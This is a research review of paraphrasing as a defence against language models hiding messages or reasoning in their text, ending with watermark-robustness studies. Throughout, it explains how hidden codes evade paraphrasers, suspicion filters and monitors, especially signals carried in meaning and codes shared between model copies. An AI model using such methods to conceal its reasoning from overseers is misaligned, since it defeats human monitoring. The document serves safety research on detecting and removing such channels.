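The first experiments with paraphrasing as a defence date from 2023. Researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, reworded an existing model's reasoning to see whether the model depended on the exact wording. Later that year, Roger and Greenblatt hid messages in text and measured how much of them survived paraphrasing.

### Rewording an existing model's reasoning

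Models often answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first. If the improvement came from information hidden in the punctuation and word choice, rewording the reasoning should make the answers worse.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then had a language model reword the first sentence, the first two, and so on, without showing it the question, to keep it from steering the text towards the right answer. The original model continued from the reworded opening and chose an answer. They did not reword the whole chain of thought because its last sentences usually state the answer, which any paraphrase would keep.

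On almost every task, accuracy with the reworded reasoning closely matched accuracy with the original. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the wording was unlikely to encode the information that made written reasoning improve accuracy. Most of the evidence for this comes from algebra problems, where writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. It raised accuracy by less than five percentage points on six other tasks and lowered it on the eighth.

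The experiment also had no positive control, meaning a model known to hide information in its wording. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, later supplied one by training a model to write its reasoning in a fixed code. They compared p, the probability the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, with p′, the probability after a paraphrase of that reasoning, and computed the score

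(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

The score is 0 if paraphrasing makes no difference and approaches −1 if it makes the answer very unlikely. For example, a drop in the answer's probability from 90% to 30% gives about −0.84. The score identified the model trained to use a code, but the signal was clearest early in training and faded later on one of the three tasks. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence against a hidden code if the model may have been trained to use one for a long time.

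### A model with a planted code

Since existing models did not seem to hide their reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt trained one to do it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions and an invented biography of the user, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only through a small calculation. A model trained to answer at once matched the user's views 54% of the time, while one trained to encode the result of the calculation in its choice of opening sentence matched them 80% of the time, with no visible reasoning about the user. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no improvement, so the gain came from the code, not the extra words.

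The model failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs, even with 2,000 worked examples. The researchers supplied the code themselves and left open whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce one.

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised certain words in their reasoning. The models replaced the penalised words with others and went on reasoning as before. On one task, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing, when the researchers inserted a fixed substitute at the start of the reasoning, so the model was relying on the substitutes. However, the only monitor was a list of forbidden strings, and a code that gets past such a list may not survive a paraphrase.

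### Encode, paraphrase, decode, score

Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that could call on language models to hide and recover messages. They did this instead of training a model to hide messages as well as possible, which would have been expensive and might still have missed the best methods. They tested each program in four steps.

1. The encoder receives a question Q and a random message M of n bits, and returns an answer that contains the hidden message, A₁ = E(Q, M).
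2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer as A₂ = P(Q, A₁).
3. The decoder, which knows the question and the code, guesses the message, M̂ = D(Q, A₂).
4. A judge scores the quality of both A₁ and A₂.

Without the last step, the encoder could send a lot of hidden information by writing nonsense, and the paraphraser could block all of it by deleting the answer. The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The score was the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated above a reference answer from an older model.

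The programs hid messages in several ways. Two adapted watermarks, which slightly change how likely a model is to choose particular words so that a program can later detect the pattern. In the other four, the model was instructed to hide the message in its choice of opening sentence, in an irrelevant personal detail, or in made-up acronyms and names, or to devise its own method. Messages in these four ranged from 4 to 30 bits.

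Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-4 for most of the encoding and GPT-3.5-Turbo for the paraphrasing, to imitate a weaker, trusted model rewriting a stronger model's text. They couldn't use GPT-4 for the watermarks, which require access to the model's word probabilities, because OpenAI did not provide them. They used Llama 2 instead, a small open model weaker than the paraphraser, so the watermark results don't show how well paraphrasing by a weaker model works against a stronger one.

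The tests used two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The plain version told it to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware version also showed it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant to the answer. A personal detail unrelated to the question should survive the plain version but not the context-aware one.

The questions were 256 varied, often open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and 254 algebra problems from AQUA-RAT, which Lanham and colleagues had used earlier. For the algebra problems, the judge considered only how good the reasoning looked, because the final answer is so short that any paraphraser can copy it.

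### From a success rate to a number of bits

The decoder recovers the whole message correctly in some fraction f of the answers. To turn f into bits, Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a message either arrives intact or is completely scrambled, so that a wrong guess is equally likely to be any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages. The capacity estimate is then

C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1 − f)·log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

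The first term is the length of the message. The other two add up to the uncertainty that remains after the decoder has guessed.

For a 4-bit message that arrives intact half of the time, n = 4 and f = 0.5. The second term is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, and the third is 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5), or about 2.45. That leaves 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits. This is less than half of the message, which would be 2 bits, mostly because the receiver does not know which guesses are right. A decoder that guessed at random would be right one time in sixteen, and the formula would then give exactly zero.

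The estimate is too low if messages arrive partly intact. Suppose a decoder always gets 29 bits of a 30-bit message right and one wrong, in an unpredictable place. Then f is zero and the formula gives almost nothing, but about 25 bits have got through. Roger and Greenblatt knew this, and compared their estimate with two others that count partly correct messages. They found that the choice of estimate made little difference to their results.

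A poor decoder also lowers f, even if the message is still in the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models hide messages in 7,200 texts. In 168 of them, a program could reconstruct a message that the decoding model had missed. When three models tried to decode the same 158 texts, one recovered 157 messages, another 19 and the third only one. Tailor and colleagues did not use a paraphraser, but their results show that a low f after paraphrasing may be due to a bad decoder rather than a good defence.

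They also found the opposite error. When they changed one character of a hidden message, a decoder still returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases. The random bits in the 2023 test partly protect against this, since a decoder can't infer the missing part of a random string from the rest.

### Under two bits per answer

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits. Only the made-up acronyms and the methods the model devised itself got more than 1 bit through, and these lowered answer quality the most. GPT-3.5's algebra answers were about 750 characters long, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per thousand characters, in line with the headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte.

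An answer can hold far more than two bits. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of Llama 2's answers and found an average of 783 bits on AlpacaEval and 521 bits on the algebra problems. Two bits is about a quarter of one percent of 783. None of the codes tried to use anything close to the full amount, so this comparison doesn't show that the paraphraser removed the other 781 bits.

How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the kind of question. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8%, even when the answers contained no hidden message. On the algebra problems, the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models.

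A context-aware paraphraser might have solved the problem itself without using GPT-4's reasoning. To check this, Roger and Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 only GPT-4's final answer and had it write new reasoning for that answer. They also tried removing the reasoning or replacing it with a fixed text. Paraphrasing scored higher than all of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage, so the paraphraser evidently used GPT-4's reasoning.

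Paraphrasing did not always preserve the meaning exactly. In one published example, the original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase gives the correct product, 1/208. So a paraphraser may change a number even when told to keep all relevant information.

At 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote would have added about 5% to the cost. It would also have made users wait about 50% longer, because GPT-3.5 was twice as fast as GPT-4.

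### Why some messages got through

Made-up acronyms and names remained after paraphrasing because the paraphraser could not always distinguish them from real ones. If a story takes place in a town with an odd name, a faithful paraphrase keeps the name.

Roger and Greenblatt give a simple model of this leak. Suppose that the decoder notices a hidden message a fraction q of the time, that the paraphraser does so equally often, and that their successes are independent. An n-bit message gets through if the decoder notices it and the paraphraser does not, so the average number of bits per answer is roughly

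n · q(1 − q)

For n = 30 and q = 0.1, this is 30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits, even though both sides miss nine messages out of ten. All 30 bits get through in 9% of the answers, and none do in the rest. A defence that lets through an average of less than 3 bits per answer can therefore still occasionally let through a complete message.

If the decoder and the paraphraser detect the same share of messages, the leak is greatest when each detects half, at an average of 7.5 bits per answer. In practice, a decoder that has information about where the messages are hidden should detect more than the paraphraser does. If the decoder detects nine in ten and the paraphraser only one in ten, the average rises to 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3 bits.

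Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a suspicion filter, in which GPT-3.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain something hidden, and answers with high ratings were penalised. This could rule out the most blatant acronyms. However, a filter, like a paraphraser, lets some hidden information through if its errors are independent of the decoder's. When the researchers adjusted the acronym code to take the filter into account, it still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality. GPT-3.5 produced the hidden messages, the paraphrases and the suspicion ratings, so the experiment does not show what a stronger model could get past a weaker filter.

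### How far the figure can be trusted

Roger and Greenblatt regard 3 bits per kilobyte as a cautious estimate. If their codes are at least as good as any a model could use, a model can't hide more than the codes did. The codes had some advantages that a model might lack. The programs could run long computations, the sender and receiver had agreed on the code beforehand, and people can spend hundreds of hours looking for a good one. A model might have to invent its own code and share it with a copy that sees a very different conversation.

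They acknowledge that the estimate could also be too low, because a model might, after long reinforcement learning, exploit regularities of language that no human designer has noticed. They also did not test codes designed around the paraphraser's weaknesses, so the only adaptive attack they tested was the code adjusted to the suspicion filter.

The paraphraser is trusted because it is weak, but its weakness also limits what it can do. It may recognise that a choice could hide a message but be unable to make a different one. For example, Roger and Greenblatt say it may not be able to replace a large prime number in cryptographic code with another. It may also not understand the text well enough to change it safely. Two steps in a program can sometimes be swapped without affecting the result, but knowing when may require a deep understanding of the whole program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest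 penalising models for such choices, for example when they do not take their prime numbers from a standard library. They expected the problem to get worse as the gap between the strongest models and the trusted ones widened.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a weak paraphraser might miss important things, while one as capable as the model it checks might be misaligned too and collude with it. The paper also warns that the proposal to paraphrase a long chain of thought at intervals could fail if the intervals are too long. The model can then do a lot of hidden reasoning and state the result in plain language, and the paraphraser would scramble the hidden steps but preserve the conclusion.

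### Codes that survived

Later experiments cast doubt on how widely Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 result applies. Anwar and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 paper by Mathew and colleagues, as evidence that models trained against an overseer can develop hidden communication, and that some codes resist paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt had programmed or requested every hidden message, so their tests could not show whether hidden communication emerges without such instructions.

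Anwar and colleagues also tested paraphrasing on very simple codes. They trained an open model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly conveyed one fact about the applicant, and to decide on the loan from the summary alone. Without a paraphraser, the decisions were always correct. A reader who did not know the code could decide correctly about 70% of the time from the applicant's finances.

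The researchers first used a mild paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Roger's 2025 work on mathematical reasoning. It left accuracy at 100% and 96% for two signals in the layout of the summary. For two signals in the wording, accuracy was still 84% for one but fell to 50% for the other. A more aggressive paraphraser reduced accuracy for all four signals to between 38% and 74%, but neither paraphraser had much effect on signals in the meaning.

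The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. The quality score from 2023 might not have caught such an error, because the judge compared each paraphrase with a separate reference answer rather than with the original text. The small loss of quality on algebra problems therefore does not guarantee that a paraphraser preserves the facts in other kinds of text.

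Roger and Greenblatt only gave their paraphraser instructions, and left it to others to train one for the purpose. Anwar and colleagues trained one on a task in which a model had learned to track coin flips in code words. They rewarded the paraphraser for reducing the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than an equally able reader who does not. They also penalised it if the paraphrase changed the original model's answer. The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap, mainly by putting the hidden information into words that the reader who did not know the code could use. However, it was trained against a single model that used four code words and was frozen, so the model could not change its code in response.

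## What can a rewrite that preserves meaning not remove?

A paraphraser that keeps the meaning of a text also keeps any message the sender put into that meaning, however good the paraphraser is. A short argument from information theory turns this into a lower limit on how much hidden information gets through.

### Deriving the floor

Let M be the hidden message, X the text that the sender writes and Y the paraphrase that the receiver sees. Let S(X) stand for everything about X that the paraphraser has to preserve. A faithful paraphrase then satisfies

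S(Y) = S(X)

The receiver can always ignore the wording of Y and look only at what it says. Ignoring part of a text can't add information about M (a case of the data-processing inequality), so Y holds at least as much information about M as its meaning does:

I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; S(Y)) = I(M; S(X))

The right-hand side is the information the sender put into the choice of meaning. All of it survives, no matter how thoroughly the paraphraser rewords the text.

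The total splits exactly into two parts:

I(M; Y) = I(M; S(X)) + I(M; Y | S(X))

The last term is what the paraphrase's wording and layout reveal about the message to someone who already knows the meaning. It would be zero if the paraphraser wrote the new text from the meaning alone, without drawing on the original text. Real paraphrasers don't fully achieve this, so some of the signal in the wording usually gets through as well. Better paraphrasing can reduce only this term.

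For example, suppose a model solves a series of problems, each with four equally good methods. The sender and receiver have numbered the methods, and every message is equally likely, so the choice of method carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits per problem. A paraphraser can rename the unknowns and reword every sentence, but if it has to preserve the solution, it can't change the method, and the receiver still gets both bits. Fifty problems carry 100 bits. Roger and Greenblatt's codes seldom got more than 2 bits per answer past their paraphraser, so a free choice among four methods would do about as well as the best of them.

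A sender who wants to look ordinary can convey less information. If honest solvers use one method 85% of the time and each of three others 5% of the time, a sender who matches those frequencies can convey at most about 0.85 bits per problem.

A careless paraphraser that sometimes changes the method by mistake doesn't remove the signal either. If it switches to one of the other three methods, chosen at random, in a fraction e of the solutions, the capacity is

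2 − h(e) − e · log₂ 3

With one mistake in ten, the capacity is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits per problem. It reaches zero only at e = 3/4, when the paraphraser in effect picks the method at random.

A paraphraser can also leave its own traces in a text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts without changing their content. They then trained a second model on the paraphrases. Its preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts had nothing to do with the animal or expressed dislike of it. The trait came from the paraphraser, and passing it on required training the second model on the texts, not just having it read them. Still, the result shows that a paraphrase can carry a trait that is not part of its meaning, so a defender has to be able to trust the paraphraser.

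### Messages in plain view

Steganography researchers knew about this kind of channel long before language models. In *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, Craver (1998) asked how two prisoners could communicate secretly if they had agreed on no secret before their imprisonment and the warden could alter their letters. Craver's solution added a "supraliminal" channel, which the warden can read but cannot modify, to the usual hidden, or subliminal, one.

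The warden lets the information pass because it looks like ordinary content. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, by Craver, Li and Yu, gives the example of a very short message that determines the subject of a picture. The warden can add a lot of noise to the picture without changing its subject.

The prisoners' difficulty is producing innocent content that has the required meaning. *Public Key Steganography* points out that Craver simply assumed a function F that turns content into a value, and the ability to produce, for any value y, some content x with F(x) = y. (F plays the same part as S in the derivation above.) Ten years after Craver's first paper, *A supraliminal channel in a videoconferencing application* (Craver, Li and colleagues, 2008) still described generating innocent-looking content automatically as a difficult problem. It avoided the problem by using the animated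 backdrops of a video chat program, which are artificial anyway. Language models have since removed most of the difficulty for text, because they can write fluent text to almost any specification.

Craver himself later questioned whether a channel that a warden cannot disturb is physically possible. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) showed that without a shared secret key, the number of errors a warden needs to derail a hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover. Spreading a message over more material therefore makes it more fragile, because the warden has to damage a smaller share of the bits. If 100 errors are enough in a stream of 10,000 bits, growth at that rate means that 1,000 are enough in a million, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

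Their law does not apply when the sender and receiver already share a key. Copies of one model might have something that serves as a key, because they have the same weights. So might a model that writes notes to itself, because it does not have to agree on a code with anyone else. It would be harder for two unrelated models, because they would first have to agree on a code while the warden monitors them.

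### How much has to stay?

The floor depends on what S includes, which the defender can partly choose. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of fidelity that is still acceptable to users but low enough to destroy hidden communication. They built an active warden, which rewrites traffic as it passes, into a network firewall.

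Network traffic suits this approach because its formats have official specifications. If the specification tells receivers to ignore a field, the warden can overwrite that field and no honest user will notice. Fisk and colleagues call such material structured. Images are unstructured because no specification lists which details matter. The warden can add noise to them only up to the point where people object.

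In its description of the project, Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that a warden could completely eliminate "any subliminal or covert channels" from structured material. The paper claims this only for certain channels. The narrower claim is correct, because a field the receiver needs has to arrive unchanged, and a sender who is free to choose its value can signal with it.

Ordinary prose is closer to the images than to the network traffic, but a defender can still ask what the reader needs. In the example of the four methods, a reader who wants only the final number doesn't need the solution, so the paraphraser can delete it. If only one answer is correct, a sender who wants to look honest has to give that answer and can't use it to signal anything. A reader who has to check the solution needs to see a method, though not necessarily the sender's. The paraphraser could pick one of the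 four at random and solve the problem again with it, which would remove both hidden bits and still give the reader a solution to check.

But such a rewriter would have to be able to solve the problem itself, and the usual proposal uses a paraphraser weaker than the model it checks. The difficulty is greater for a chain of thought, because the strong model would have to continue from a weaker model's steps instead of its own.

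### Six planted signals

The loan experiment of Anwar and colleagues directly tests what a rewrite that preserves meaning cannot remove, because they planted signals in layout, wording and meaning, the three places where a text can hold them. They built the data so that an applicant's nationality decided every loan, and tested two signals for nationality in each place. One of the meaning signals was to describe the same facts about an applicant more or less favourably, and the other was to raise concerns that had no basis in the application.

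To plant a signal, the researchers instructed a model to follow a rule when writing summaries and discarded any summary that broke the rule or named the nationality. They then trained a model on the remaining summaries without showing it the rule, and trained it on the loan decisions as a separate task. For paraphrasing, they used a copy of this model without that training and gave it either mild or aggressive instructions. The mild instructions told it to write in a standard style and keep all details. The aggressive instructions told it to disrupt every possible hiding place and preserve only the meaning.

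The table shows how often the model made the correct decision on 1,000 new summaries per signal, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how often the aggressive paraphraser damaged the content, in a sample of 100 summaries per signal.

| Place of the signal | No paraphrase | Mild | Aggressive | Content damaged by the aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (a) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 12% |
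| Layout (b) | 100% | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Wording (a) | 100% | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Wording (b) | 100% | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Meaning (a) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Meaning (b) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The two signals carried by meaning survived almost intact, even under heavy rewording. In the aggressive paraphrases of these summaries, 68% of the pairs of neighbouring words for one signal and 83% for the other did not occur in the original. The mild paraphraser changed much less, with between 27% and 54% of its word pairs new across the six signals, which helps to explain why even a signal in the layout could survive unchanged.

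Accuracy for one wording signal was 38%, which is worse than chance, because the paraphraser's changes pushed the model towards the wrong decision. A receiver who noticed this could reverse every decision and be right 62% of the time. That is still below the roughly 70% possible from the applicants' finances alone, but here too the low accuracy may reflect a bad decoder more than a good defence.

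### The price of aggressive rewriting

The aggressive paraphraser damaged 16% of the summaries. For example, it turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000", twelve years into "a decade and a half" and "full-time" work into "permanent" work. It also sometimes added claims that were not in the original.

Errors like these can shift decisions in one direction. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal to a model that had learned to judge loans from ordinary summaries. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered the model's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but that figure hid most of a shift towards approval. Accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applicants who should have been accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those who should have been rejected. The paraphrases used vague wording that left out high expenses and other warning signs that would have led to a rejection.

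The damage figures are rough. The same model wrote the paraphrases and compared them with the originals, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

Anwar and colleagues note several limits to their results. They planted the signals with explicit examples, and signals that emerge during ordinary training may be noisier and easier to destroy. The setting was synthetic, and each summary contained just one simple code, whereas a real case might combine several. Loan summaries also leave a writer a lot of freedom in what to say. Mathematical reasoning leaves less, though the choice of which approach to try first can still carry a signal. The researchers conclude only that paraphrasing can fail. But for signals in meaning, the limit on what a meaning-preserving rewrite can remove does not depend on how the signal arose, which is a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

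Zhou and May's results on mathematical and scientific reasoning fit this expectation. Even their informed paraphraser did not remove all of the signal.

### Telling removal from damage

If a decoder does worse after paraphrasing, the paraphraser may have removed the hidden signal, or it may have damaged the honest content that the decoder also used. The steganographic gap distinguishes between these explanations by comparing the decoder with an equally able reader who doesn't know the code.

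For each reader, the tester measures how much the text improves performance on some task. If U is the best score a reader can reach, for example the percentage of correct decisions, the gain is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

The gap is the difference between the two gains:

Δ = I_informed − I_uninformed

Dividing by I_informed gives a normalised gap, which is the share of the informed reader's gain that the uninformed reader misses.

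Suppose both readers would be right half of the time without the text. With the text, the informed reader is right 90% of the time and the uninformed reader 70%. The gains are 40 and 20 percentage points, so the gap is 20 points and the normalised gap is 0.5. Suppose a paraphrase then reduces the informed reader's accuracy to 75%. If the uninformed reader is still right 70% of the time, the gap has shrunk to 5 points and most of the hidden signal has gone. If the uninformed reader's accuracy has dropped to 55%, the gap is still 20 points, so the paraphrase has damaged the content but left the signal in place.

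In the loan experiment, the aggressive paraphraser reduced the gap from 52 to 13 points for one layout signal and from 34 to 8 for the other. The gap hardly changed for the two meaning signals, going from 48 to 42 points and from 28 to 30. The uninformed reader's accuracy changed by less than three points in every case, which confirms that the large drops came from the loss of the signals.

For both wording signals, the gap became negative, at −32 and −21 points. The reader with the code did worse than the reader without it because it kept using a code that the paraphraser had scrambled. By definition, the gap compares the best that each reader could do, and the reader with the code could always ignore it and just read the summary. A clearly negative gap between equally able readers therefore means that the experiment underestimated the reader with the code. The result shows that this decoder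 failed, but not how well one retrained on paraphrased summaries would do.

A large gap may also simply mean that the uninformed reader is weak or unprepared. For one layout signal, that reader did badly partly because the summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones it had learned from. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest comparing several readers of different ability.

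Unlike mutual information, which is measured in bits, the gap measures how useful a hidden message is. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, while a long message produces none if it is irrelevant to the task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but is useful for another task. The gap can also be zero if the message is useful only when combined with a fact that the test left out. Anyone using the gap to judge a paraphraser therefore needs a good idea of what a hidden message would be used for.

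### Exposing a message instead of removing it

Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap, and it avoids the floor in a different way. A paraphraser can shrink the gap by making the text less useful to the informed reader or more useful to the uninformed one. Training penalised changes to the informed reader's answer, which left only the second option. Before paraphrasing, the uninformed reader missed 92% of the informed reader's gain. The paraphraser trained to shrink this gap closed nearly all of it, whereas one trained only to preserve the answers did not.

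The hidden information was still in the text, consistent with the limit on what a rewrite that preserves meaning can remove, but it was no longer hidden. This helps someone who wants to read a model's reasoning, but not someone who wants to keep a message from arriving, because the receiver can still read it, as can everyone else.

The method also needs a task with known correct answers where the hidden information makes a difference, and a reader that already knows the code. Without such a reader, a defender can try giving an uninformed reader more time. When the researchers made uninformed models reason longer about the same coded texts, the models worked out the code more often and the gap shrank.

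### Are signals in meaning a smaller danger?

A defender could accept that paraphrasing cannot remove signals carried in a text's meaning, but argue that this matters little because such signals are rarer, slower and easier to notice than signals in wording.

Signals in a text's meaning may well be rarer than signals in its wording, but there is little evidence either way. Anwar and colleagues took the loan task from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model rewarded for correct decisions learned to carry an applicant's nationality in the content of its summaries, without anyone planting the signal. How often such signals appear without a paraphraser is also weak evidence of how often they would appear if training favoured signals that survive paraphrasing.

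Older work supports the claim that these channels are slower. Craver and colleagues described supraliminal channels as low-bitrate, and Crawford and Aycock (2009), in *Supraliminal Audio Steganography*, thought most of them were too slow for anything beyond exchanging keys. In the example of the four methods, a message of 1,000 bits would take 500 problems, whereas the wording of a single algebra answer in Roger and Greenblatt's tests had an entropy of about 500 bits. The low rate matters most for encoded reasoning, which has to store many intermediate results.

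However, a low rate doesn't protect against hidden messages when a short one is enough. In the loan experiment, one bit decided each case. The rate can also be higher when the task is open-ended. The writer of a story chooses its characters, setting and plot, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep them all. Ten independent choices among four equally natural options carry 20 bits.

The claim that monitors would notice such signals more easily is the strongest part of the reply, because monitors read what a text says. If a summary raises concerns with no basis in the application, a monitor can catch this by comparing the two. Some signals in meaning are not secret. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to reveal the expected loan decision through the tone of its summaries. A reader with no special training predicted the decision as well as the model itself did (both were 88% accurate),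 so there was no positive gap.

That openness may not last. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in the earlier work also began with a signal anyone could read, but after much more training it switched to one that gave it an advantage over an outside reader. A signal that puts true facts in a better or worse light can also look like ordinary judgement in any single summary. A monitor can detect it only by comparing many summaries and checking whether their tone varies with something it shouldn't, such as nationality. This requires the original applications and some idea of what to look for, and paraphrasing the summaries supplies neither.

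## What has the contest between watermarks and paraphrasers shown?

Watermark researchers have spent years redesigning hidden signals to survive paraphrasing, while others have built better paraphrasers to remove them. This research comes closer than any other to testing paraphrasing against adaptive attackers.

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer adds to a model's output so that a detector can recognise the text later. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes watermarking as a special case of steganography. If a university checks essays for a chatbot's watermark, a student can try to avoid detection by having the essay reworded. The student has the warden's role in the prisoners' problem, but the watermark literature calls the student the attacker, so a successful attack on a watermark corresponds to a successful defence against hidden messages.

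Watermarks are only a partial match for messages that a model hides on its own. A watermark's designer controls how the model picks its words and holds a secret key, which a model hiding messages might lack. But a watermark has to work on any text, and its detector usually has access to neither the prompt nor the model, while a copy of the model reading hidden messages might have both.

### Counting green tokens

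Language models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token is chosen. The division depends on the previous token, so anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists from the text. The model slightly favours green tokens. This preference changes almost nothing where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the watermark builds up only where the text leaves a choice.

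The detector counts the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what a writer who ignored the rule would produce. With γ = 1/2, such a writer would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text. The watermarked model used 159.5 on average, which gives z = 8.4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000, and detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts.

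A moderate number of edits does not remove the watermark. Suppose all of a text's 1,000 tokens are green and a rewriter who knows the rule changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, because it also alters the list for the next token. If every change does this, 600 green tokens remain and the score is 6.3. A rewriter who doesn't know the rule would turn about 200 tokens red, for a score of about 19.

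### Why length helps the detector

A paraphraser changes much more of the text, but rarely all of it. Suppose that after paraphrasing each token is green with probability γ(1 + ε), so that ε measures how much of the preference for green remains. The number of tokens needed for an expected score of z is then

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 1/2 and z = 4, the detector needs 16/ε² tokens. The watermarked model above had an ε of about 0.6, so 45 tokens were enough. If paraphrasing reduces ε to 0.2, the detector needs 400 tokens, and if it reduces ε to 0.06, the detector needs about 4,400. A paraphraser that removes nine tenths of the preference therefore increases the text needed a hundredfold, but with enough text the detector still succeeds unless ε is zero.

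*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula and explains why ε seldom reaches zero. Paraphrasers reuse names, long words and short phrases from the original, and the tokens in these often keep their colours.

How quickly ε falls depends on the paraphraser. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built one called DIPPER to test detectors. They trained it on passages from different English translations of the same novels, and gave it separate settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. They applied it to watermarked texts of 300 tokens, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

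Before paraphrasing, the detector caught every text from one model, GPT2-XL. It caught 97% when roughly 20% of the words were changed, 86% when 40% were changed and 69% when 60% were changed. When the text was also heavily reordered, the detector still caught 57%. Detection fell similarly for a larger model, from 99.9% to 53%. By an automatic measure of similarity, about 94% of the most heavily reworded texts kept their meaning.

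Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how text length affects watermark detection after paraphrasing. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After paraphrasing by DIPPER or GPT-3.5, the AUC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Volunteers who tried to remove the watermark by hand did better than the programs, but the detector could usually still find it after about 800 tokens, even at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

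The two groups drew opposite conclusions from compatible results. A detector that misses nearly half of the paraphrased texts is easy for a student with one short essay to evade, but it works well for a developer who can collect many pages from the same source. A defender against hidden messages, like the student, is trying to remove a signal by paraphrasing, but often has to do so across as much text as the developer collects, because a model may write thousands of pages. A weak signal repeated across those pages could get through even if it were undetectable in any one answer.

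Paraphrasing also helps the defender when it shortens the text. GPT-3.5 often cut the length of long texts, sometimes by more than half, which left the detector fewer tokens to count. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once, but repeated paraphrasing can weaken watermarks substantially, according to *SemTrace* (2026). Some evidence of the watermark still survives moderate rewriting if the text is long enough.

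### Marks in the meaning

Designers responded by putting the signal in the text's meaning instead of in individual tokens. Language models represent meanings numerically, and a meaning-based watermark typically divides the space of these representations into regions and steers the text towards regions that a key selects. A paraphrase should stay in the same region because it has to keep the meaning.

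In practice this helps only partly. *PASA* (2026) tested such a watermark against DIPPER with 60% of the words changed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector identified 56–59% of the texts, whether or not DIPPER also reordered them. Two token-based schemes designed to survive editing detected only 11.5% and 13.5% under strong reordering. However, *PASA*'s figures are close to the 53–57% that Krishna and colleagues measured for the original token watermark in 2023. The tests used different models and settings, so the similarity does not rule out progress, but the best detection rates under heavy paraphrasing are still far from 100%.

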